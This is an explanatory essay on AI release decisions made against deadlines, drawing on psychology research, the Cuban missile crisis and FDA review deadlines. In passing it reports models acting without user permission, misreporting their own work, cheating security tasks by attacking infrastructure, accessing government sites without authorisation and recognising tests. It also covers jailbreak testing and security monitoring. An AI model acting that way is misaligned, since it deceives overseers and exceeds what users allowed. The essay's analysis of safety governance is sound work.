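# AI Safety Decisions Made Against an Imposed Deadline

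## The decisions, the deadlines and who decides

AI companies often have to make safety decisions by a deadline that someone else has set. On 28 September 2026, one day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would hold back its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been days or weeks from launch. In internal tests, the model had continued tasks without asking the user's permission and had sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

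An imposed deadline is a time limit that comes from outside the safety question being decided. The conference was a mild example. OpenAI was aiming only for some time in October, and it was unclear whether a new version of Astra would be among the conference announcements at all, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Other limits are stricter. A stock exchange opens at its usual hour whether or not the testers have finished, and an official who demands an answer by five o'clock may act immediately after that.

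### From training run to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a huge body of text and other data. In post-training, the company shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good attempts. Engineers save copies of the model, called "snapshots", during training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also kept a "helpful only" version of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview so that testers could see what the model could do without any safeguards. Anyone working to a deadline has to account for the model changing during testing, because a result from one snapshot may not hold for the version that customers get.

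Staff begin to use a new model weeks before the public does, often as an agent, a model that can run code and operate other software by itself. An agent that misbehaves at this stage can damage the company's own systems, so Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review of its alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking" tests, which a model must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

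Meanwhile, the company's own teams and outside organisations test successive versions, engineers add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the company picks a version to launch. The company may limit who can use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

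### Safety testing, system cards and safety frameworks

In safety testing, people look for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour in a model before its release or use. Some tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company's experts set Astra against a well-protected browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. Other tests measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave its models very hard security tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests; Astra never did. Testers also attack the safeguards, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model out of refusing. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6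 Sol.

Numbers like these seldom settle a release decision alone. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its account of Astra's alignment tests, saying that a lack of failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the signs that the model can recognise a test. At Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most concrete tests that staff could learn little more from them. Staff fell back on trends in past scores and colleagues' impressions, evidence that Anthropic rated as noisy or subjective. Late in testing, they also found oversights that had put them at risk of underestimating the model. People may therefore still be learning important things in the last days before a launch, and they have to use judgment to weigh what they learn.

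A system card is a company's report on the safety tests of a model. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch and revised it several times that month, once to correct health-test scores from a misconfigured run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the usual topics: biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, the model's ability to speed up AI research, the safeguards, and internal use. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess all its models together. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must explain, in the system card or elsewhere, how the new model changes the assessment.

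A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level. The third version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk and less on whether a model has crossed a given threshold.

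These rules leave companies considerable discretion. Anthropic says it chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, the company commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. Such a record helps when someone later has to decide quickly whether the conditions have changed.

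### The go/no-go decisions

A go/no-go decision is the choice of whether to go ahead with or hold a release, a training run or a contract, or one of the steps leading up to it.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, or to let one continue after a bad sign. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept a larger run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its advanced training, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). A company next decides whether to use the model internally, and then whether to release it. It can also choose a limited release, with fewer users, weaker abilities or stronger filters.

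After release, the company may have to decide whether to roll back a model or update, which means withdrawing it and restoring the earlier version. By then people have built work and habits around the product, and some will object to losing it. The company may also have to negotiate a contract with a large customer, such as a defence ministry, that wants certain uses of the model, and decide which of them to permit. Safety tests can inform that decision but are not enough to settle it, and the contract's wording may bind the company for years.

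After a failure, someone must also decide whom to tell, how much to disclose and how soon, often before the engineers know what went wrong. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had to make these decisions in 2026 about agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation.

### Who takes part

The work begins with the safety team. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head of preparedness OpenAI was seeking would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), run capability tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions.

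At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several parts of the company, then considers whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may advise the company to go ahead, test further or strengthen the safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair and promised that executives would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases.

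OpenAI (2024) had already described this order of review, decision and oversight in May 2024, in a statement that also mentioned a need for more safety-testing time before major launches. The order is weak under a deadline because the chief executive and other leaders who make the final decision are also responsible for the launch date, the investors and the customers, while the people closest to the test results can only advise. A board committee can correct for this, but only if the executives tell it what it needs to know early enough.

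At Anthropic, specialists document their findings about a new model and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the model bears on the company's latest Risk Report. The officer rules only on risk and leaves the commercial side of a release to others.

External testers are people or organisations outside the company, including government bodies, that test its model, usually for a limited period. They supply evidence for decisions that the company makes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for testers. They sign confidentiality agreements, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and their payment never depends on the result. Some get versions of the model with fewer safeguards or can read its written reasoning. Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government organisations,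 access to Claude Mythos Preview for testing.

Regulators are less directly involved. Under the Californian and European rules, companies publish their frameworks and report certain incidents. Governments also receive information informally. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House in August 2026 that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

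### Where imposed deadlines come from

Imposed deadlines differ in who sets them and how much time they leave. The lengths below are rough and run from when the company starts to feel the pressure.

| Source | Who fixes the time | What falls due | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival launch | A competitor | A release of one's own | Days to weeks |
| Event date | The company or an event's organisers | Something to announce | Weeks, then a fixed day |
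| Market opening | A stock exchange | A statement or settlement that investors will trade on | Hours, or a weekend |
| Funding round or share sale | Investors, banks and the company | Evidence of growth, and no unexplained trouble | Weeks or longer |
| Government ultimatum | An official | Acceptance or refusal of terms | Hours to days |
| News story | Reporters and the public | An explanation or a correction | Hours to days |
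| Legal reporting limit | A law or a code of practice | A report to an authority | Hours to weeks |

Several of these can apply at once. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic moving towards possibly different release timetables while both prepared to offer shares to the public, so each had to consider a rival and future investors. On the Tuesday after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to open the conference in San Francisco, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI.

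The length of a deadline largely determines what work can be done before it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early version, with the separate biological filters off, had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Updated versions arrived on 6 November, and OpenAI supplied one that refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

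Four days were enough for a warning, and about two and a half weeks were enough for a warning, a repair and a second check. This example covers only one tester in one field, and other work takes longer. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst misuse of a model anyone could download, the review alone took several weeks. With only hours left, a company can do almost none of this and has to choose among steps it already knows how to take, such as holding the release, limiting it to fewer users or restoring an earlier version.

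### Deadlines that come from the danger

Some deadlines are part of the safety problem itself. If an attacker is using a model to break into a hospital's computers, or an agent has escaped its contained environment, the harm grows while people wait, and nobody can extend the deadline. In OpenAI's own research systems, for example, automatic monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

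If nobody decides within half an hour, OpenAI's research systems pause by default. A launch date commonly has the opposite default, since preparations continue and the model is released unless someone stops it in time.

An outside deadline can also coincide with one set by the danger itself. For example, a released model may be giving users harmful advice while a reporter wants a comment by evening. The harm is a reason to act at once, perhaps with a rollback, but the reporter's deadline is no reason to announce a cause that the engineers have not confirmed. The urgency is real if waiting would add to the harm even without the outside deadline. Legal reporting deadlines have features of both kinds, since lawmakers choose the number of days but an authority may need the report to warn others.

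An imposed deadline does not always make a decision worse. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its conference. Anyone who makes or judges such decisions needs to know when a time limit does make them worse, and what people can do beforehand to prevent it.

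## How time pressure changes individual and group judgment

Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from laboratory experiments in which psychologists give people a choice and a time limit, then record what they look at and choose. The stakes are small and the limits run from seconds to minutes, whereas a company facing a rival's launch has days. Drug approvals and space launches more closely resemble the company's situation, but only an experiment can give the same choice to hurried and unhurried people and compare them.

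### What people give up as time shrinks

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) begins with a computer simulation of ten rules for choosing among options that differ in several attributes. The most thorough rule multiplies each option's score on each attribute by the importance of that attribute, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that falls below a minimum on it, and then moves to the next attribute until one option remains.

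The researchers counted each mental step, such as reading a value or comparing two, as one operation. To imitate time pressure, they stopped a rule after a fixed number of operations and made it choose. They scored the choices like this:

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the thorough rule's choice with unlimited time − value of a random choice)

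Random choice scores 0 and the thorough rule with unlimited time scores 1. With only 50 operations, the thorough rule fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the kind of problem, because it could run out of time before looking at every option. Elimination by aspects still scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Under severe time pressure, a rough look at every option usually beats a careful look at some of them. A company with one day left would do better to compare release, limited release and delay on the one or two most important questions than to study the planned release in depth.

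Payne and colleagues then asked sixteen Duke University students to choose from sets of four gambles. The students knew they would play one of their choices for real money. Boxes on a screen hid the amounts and probabilities, and software recorded which boxes each student opened and for how long. In pilot tests, students without a time limit had taken about 50 seconds. With a 15-second limit, students opened about 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%), and moved a little towards comparing all the gambles on one attribute at a time, as elimination by aspects does.

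Ten other students had a milder limit of 25 seconds. They also worked faster, but showed only weak signs of focusing on the most important information and did not change how they chose. Payne and colleagues inferred from the difference between the two groups that people first speed up, then drop information, and switch to a simpler rule only when those two steps are not enough. This order is plausible, but it rests on 26 students, and nobody tracked the same person through shorter and shorter limits.

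The 15-second limit also made choices worse, with relative accuracy falling from 0.62 to 0.48. Almost all of this loss came in the first half of the session. By the second half, the students had practised on many similar problems within an hour, which the leaders of an AI company cannot do with major releases.

People adapt less well when delay itself reduces what they can earn. In experiments with this condition in *When time is money*, participants who aimed for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those who aimed to save effort. Being careful can therefore reduce people's earnings if they ignore what the delay costs them.

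Defaults also influence people more when they have less time to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports four experiments and a meta-analysis that pooled their results with those of four pilot experiments. Defaults that favoured an action had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. This happened even when participants did not know their time was limited. The usual default before a launch date is to release, so a shortage of time probably biases the decision towards launching even before anyone has weighed the evidence.

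### Hurry does not always mean more risk

*The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (Ben Zur and Breznitz, 1981) reports an early experiment in which people chose more cautiously when hurried. The 36 participants had 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between two gambles with the same average payoff but different spreads of possible results. With 8 seconds, they chose the safer gamble more often and spent more of their time looking at how much they could lose and how likely that was. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at the possible winnings.

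In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) tested how a time limit affected choices about gains and choices about losses among 176 students at the University of Amsterdam. About half had four seconds for each choice, while the others had no limit and took about six. The limit had little effect when the choice was between a sure gain and a gamble with the same average. People took the sure gain 74% of the time without the limit and 72% with it. When the choice was between a sure loss and a gamble, the limit raised the share of safe choices from 47% to 60%. The journal version of *Tempus Fugit*, published in 2013, added a second experiment and reached the same conclusion.

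The results changed again when gains and losses were both possible. In one pair of options, the first meant losing either €14 or €5, with an average loss of €8.60. The second gave an 80% chance of losing €14 and a 20% chance of winning €4, with an average loss of €10.40. Hurried students chose gambles like the second about 25 percentage points more often than unhurried ones, apparently because these offered some chance of ending ahead. A company that has fallen behind a rival may be in a similar position, since holding a release looks like a certain loss and launching offers some chance of avoiding it, though no experiment here tested such a company. Kocher and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When the screen displayed the average payoff of each option, both hurried and unhurried students chose the better option more often. Staff estimates of the consequences, prepared beforehand,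 could serve the same purpose.

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports results from about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The hurried people gambled more often to avoid a loss (53% against 46%) and less often for a gain (61% against 67%). Their choices were also less consistent.

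One of the four experiments included a group with no time rule, which helps to explain the conflict with Kocher and colleagues. Hurried people and people with no time rule both gambled on losses 45% of the time, while those who had to wait 20 seconds did so 40% of the time. The enforced wait changed decisions more than the hurry did. This gives some support to a minimum hold, a fixed waiting period before a step such as a release, although a 20-second wait in a laboratory is weak evidence about the effect of a day's wait in a company.

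Pooled research also shows mixed effects on risk taking. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, 2024) covers 213 results from 83 papers, with 65,574 participants. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in 61.5%. People became more cautious, for instance, when they faced losses rather than gains, or when the time limit was vague. In an experiment reported in *Decision making under time pressure* (Dror, Busemeyer and Basola, 1999), hurried people were more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. A critic of a hurried release therefore cannot assume that haste made the company reckless. The evidence better supports the complaints that people considered less information, relied on the default and might have decided differently on another day.

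### Facts that only one person knows

Groups have the further problem that the relevant facts are spread among their members. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a task in which each member's own information favours the wrong option and only the combined information favours the right one.

Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, put 354 students into groups of three and asked each group to choose the better of two invented cholesterol drugs. In full, the information listed 12 good points and 9 bad ones for drug B, and 9 good and 12 bad for drug A. All three members received the same six good points about A and the same six bad points about B, but only one member received each good point about B. Among people who read everything, 82% preferred B, while 87% of the group members, who had read only their own sheets, preferred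 A before the discussion.

Every group could win a cash prize in a lottery for choosing correctly, but the hurried groups qualified only if they were also among the fastest. They talked for 3.6 minutes on average, and the others for 12. Of the 58 unhurried groups, 26 (45%) chose the right drug. Of the 60 hurried groups, only 16 (27%) did. Bowman also varied what members had in front of them while they talked:

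| During the discussion, members had | Unhurried groups choosing correctly | Hurried groups choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 3 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Their own fact sheets | 13 of 29 | 7 of 30 |
| Fact sheets with their unique facts underlined | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

*Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (Bowman and Wittenbaum, 2012) describes an experiment in which hurried groups reported spending more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew. Groups with fact sheets talked more about unique facts than shared ones, especially when they had time. Underlining on the sheets seems to be a simple remedy, since hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones.

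The evidence is mixed. In a 1999 experiment with the same kind of task, Janice Kelly and Steven Karau found a weak tendency in the other direction when members strongly favoured the wrong drug. They only asked groups to imagine that they were in a rush, and Bowman attributes the result to this mild form of time pressure. A further experiment, described in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, supports Bowman's finding. Time pressure led to poorer decisions, but only in groups whose members began with a strong shared preference. A team that has worked towards a launch for months probably has such a preference.

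At an AI company, a biology tester may have seen one alarming answer, a security engineer may know that a filter failed overnight, and an outside tester may have doubts about a setup. Each of these may seem minor on its own. If the meeting is short, the chair can ask each person in turn what only they know.

### Settling too early

Groups can also stop thinking before the time is up. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, calls the wish for any definite answer the "need for closure". *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983), an early paper on the idea, reported three experiments with 344 students and trainee teachers. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that hurried people would rely more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and the first number they had heard, and that these effects would shrink when people feared that others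 would judge their answer. Later experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* confirmed the findings.

These experiments tested individuals, but Kruglanski later studied groups. In his 1991 study with Donna Webster, Israeli scouts discussed where to hold a camp, and an actor among them argued against the majority. The scouts judged the dissenter more harshly when the dissent came close to the deadline. *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), by Kruglanski and colleagues, argues that a strong need for closure makes groups press for agreement, accept a domineering leader and reject members who disagree. An engineer who raises a concern the evening before a launch should therefore expect a worse reception than if they had raised it a week earlier, even if the test result came in only that afternoon.

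Time pressure can also do some good. Bowman cites research in which product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products, and mock juries followed similar steps whatever their time limit. In *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?* (2015), Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues studied 111 project teams at work and found that the effect of time pressure depended on how actively leaders helped the team manage its time. Still, *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concluded that time pressure generally harms the quality of a group's work.

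### Threat and groupthink

An imposed deadline often comes with a threat, such as the loss of a contract or of public trust. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats. They proposed that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates control in fewer hands and falls back on familiar responses. This rigidity can help when the danger resembles earlier ones, because the familiar response is likely to work, but it does harm when the danger is new. The paper builds a theory from other people's findings, so it is better used as a warning than as proof. The warning is relevant to frontier models because they can have abilities that no earlier model had.

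The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis developed it in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) from disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Janis thought that members of a close-knit group under stress may value unity above a good decision, particularly if the group is isolated, has a domineering leader and lacks a sound procedure. They then keep their doubts to themselves, wrongly believe that everyone agrees and pressure anyone who objects.

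Later tests gave groupthink theory only patchy support. Carrie Leana (1985), in *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model*, found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer options, as Janis predicted. But members of close-knit groups held back less information than members of loosely connected ones, the reverse of his prediction. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, pointed out that much of the support came from case studies of decisions already known to have gone badly, and anyone who starts from a failure can usually find signs of groupthink in the meetings before it. The prediction about leaders has held up better than the one about closeness, so a chief executive who wants honest advice on a release should speak last, while breaking up a close-knit team would probably not help.

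### Crises and the week before the public knew

In the 1960s, the American political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, leaves little time to respond before it changes, and takes decision makers by surprise. Situations that can feel alike to the people involved may not all meet this definition. An AI company that learns its released model has leaked users' data has a crisis. A company approaching a conference with an unfinished safety test also faces a threat and a shortage of time, but it has known the date for months. Its staff can therefore avoid most of the harm that surprise causes by deciding early what they will do if the test runs late.

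The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had all three features, and it shows how much a few extra days can help. On 16 October, President John F. Kennedy learned that reconnaissance photographs showed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. That day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. They told almost nobody about the missiles, and Kennedy kept to his public schedule so that reporters would not suspect anything. For six days the advisers compared an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. They split into smaller groups that criticised each other's plans, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. By the weekend reporters had pieced together much of the story, and Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold it back. On 22 October he announced a blockade on television, and from then on he faced public time pressure. Six days later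 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and one of the advisers, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course. This is one participant's account of a success, and nobody can know how an air strike would have ended. But the record of the first day's meetings supports the claim that the favoured option changed.

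During the Cuban missile crisis, secrecy delayed the public reaction but not the work on the missile sites, so the time to decide was still limited. An AI company that finds a flaw in an unreleased model has some of the same freedom to deliberate, because customers and reporters aren't waiting for an answer, but it loses some of that freedom if it announces a launch date. If people already use the model, they remain exposed to the flaw while the company privately decides what to do.

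### When quick judgment works

Some researchers who studied experts at work, instead of students in laboratories, dispute the case against hurry. Gary Klein, a psychologist, and two colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). They examined 156 decisions, many made in under a minute. In most of them, the commanders had not compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that usually worked, and imagined how it would play out in that building. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the action or went on to the next one that came to mind. Klein called this "recognition-primed decision making". It can quickly produce a workable action if the commander has read the situation correctly.

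Speed and thoroughness can also go together in business. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) examined eight makers of small computers in a rapidly changing industry. The firms that decided fast used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, often at the same time. Their executives constantly tracked current operating figures, so they did not have to start an investigation when a choice came up. If they could not agree, the responsible manager decided after hearing the others. The fast firms also performed better, though a study of eight firms could not establish that speed was the cause. The findings suggest that a company can save time at the end by keeping its evidence current throughout training. They do not justify approving a release overnight, because even the fast decisions took a few months, compared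 with a year or more for the slow ones.

Klein had long disagreed with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors of judgment, but when they tried to settle the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed. They concluded that quick expert judgment deserves trust if the situation offers regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often have both, unlike people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure of themselves whether or not these conditions are met.

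Decisions about releasing a new frontier model mostly fail to meet these conditions. The cues are irregular, because a new model may be too capable for the tests that staff relied on, as Claude Mythos Preview was, or may behave differently when it detects a test. Feedback is slow and incomplete. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the company may find out months later or never, and if the company holds a release back, nobody learns what would have happened. Decision-makers also get little practice, since even a busy company makes only a few major releases a year. A chief executive who has launched ten models without a disaster has not necessarily learned to tell a safe one from a dangerous one.

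Some release tasks provide the repeated practice and quick feedback that make fast judgment more reliable. A tester who tries hundreds of prompts against a filter sees each result at once. An engineer who has carried out many rollbacks can tell within minutes whether restoring the earlier version has stopped an error. When only hours remain, it makes sense to trust these people's quick judgment about the filter or the rollback, but to be much more suspicious of anyone's instinct that the model as a whole is ready.

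### Signs that a group is being hurried

An observer can often tell that a group is rushing before knowing whether its decision is a bad one. Bowman's survey of earlier research includes studies in which groups short of time agreed sooner, deferred to their leader and abandoned their normal procedures. In one of the studies, speaking time became less equal but the group's decisions did not suffer, so a single sign is weak evidence of a bad decision. Nobody has tested the following list as a whole, and it is most useful to an observer who knows how the same group behaves when it has enough time.

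- The group examines one option in detail and never gives the others even a brief look.
- People mostly repeat facts that everyone in the room already has, and nobody asks the testers what they alone have seen.
- The leader states a preference at the start, a few people do most of the talking, and the rest fall in behind them.
- Members answer a late objection by complaining about its timing and leave the evidence undiscussed.
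- Someone proposes to skip a usual step, such as a second reviewer or a written record of the reasons, and the only argument for skipping it is the deadline.
- People describe the launch mainly as a way to escape a loss, and nobody has put even rough numbers on the alternatives.
- The release will go ahead if the meeting ends without a decision, although nobody present chose that default.

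## Drug approvals and space launches decided against a date

Drug regulators and space agencies also make decisions under deadlines, and their mistakes, unlike those of a student choosing between gambles in a laboratory, can kill people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of drugs under a review deadline, enough for researchers to count how many later proved dangerous. NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, and public inquiries reconstructed the decisions behind both losses.

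### The review clock of 1992

In the 1950s, the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months. Reviews grew longer after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). By 1991 the average review took 33 months, KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...*. Drug companies and patients' groups, including people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions.

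Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA undertook to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs, reduced to 10 after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Finishing a review that was already late could not help the FDA meet its target, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry once the deadline had passed.

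Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Under the new law, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the law, approvals had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the limit for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved too. The deadline clearly changed when the FDA decided, but showing that it made the decisions worse is harder.

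### Safety problems after approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They checked whether the drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new "black-box" warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), or discontinued by their makers in one of their dosage forms.

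FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal that summer. The 2012 paper repeated the comparison with 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. The table gives the odds ratios from both papers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between deadline drugs and the rest. The 2012 intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | 2008 | 2012 |
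|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The intervals are so wide because serious failures are rare. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used the FDA's own database and found only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings among 219 drugs. With numbers that small, moving two or three drugs between groups can create or remove an effect. The team, which included FDA staff, found no link between review timing and either safety problem.

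In *Time Enough for Safety*, three members of that team, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also criticized the 2012 paper directly. They reported that its data contained clear errors and that it left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant.

The FDA had its own decisions to defend, and Carpenter had a well-known finding. They also studied different years. The 2017 study covered only drugs submitted from November 1997 onward, which leaves out the first five years of the deadlines, when reviewers had the least practice working under them. Deadlines may have done more damage in those years than later, but neither side has shown this.

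### Do hard cases drift to the deadline?

Even if the figures are right, there is another possible explanation for them. Reviewers can approve a drug early if its trial results are clean. A drug with a worrying side effect needs more questions and meetings, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline comes. Such drugs would cause more problems later however careful the reviewers were. The same objection applies to AI releases, since a model that launches on the last possible day may have taken that long because its tests went badly.

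Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for that disease and the company's experience. They also matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and separately compared them with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed. The results varied somewhat with the method but mostly held up. Such adjustments cannot account for doubts that reviewers never recorded. The comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, these slowest drugs should have been the most dangerous, although some may have benefited from the extra evidence that companies supplied in the meantime.

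Dates unrelated to the drug allow a cleaner test. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), a working paper published in a journal the following year, examines when regulators approve drugs. No rule requires them to approve more by 31 December, and the FDA counts its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Yet 15% of American approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. In a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, the share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

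The researchers then counted reports of harmful effects in the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times in the same year. The American estimate is of borderline statistical significance on its own, and the European one is stronger. Each December drug also had about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

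Several checks suggest that December drugs were not simply harder to judge. They were no more novel than others, had not spent longer under review, and did not differ in disease, market size or priority status in ways that explained the result. Companies also do not seem to have timed risky applications to reach tired reviewers at Christmas. Among American drugs, those with a December deadline had no more reports than the rest, regardless of when the FDA approved them. Reviewers may have approved doubtful drugs in December that they would have questioned further in March, but in that case the date would still have done harm.

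Hurry seems to favour approval, though in principle it could just as easily lead to hasty rejections. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone can see an approval, companies and patients protest against a rejection, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. These reasons largely apply to AI releases too.

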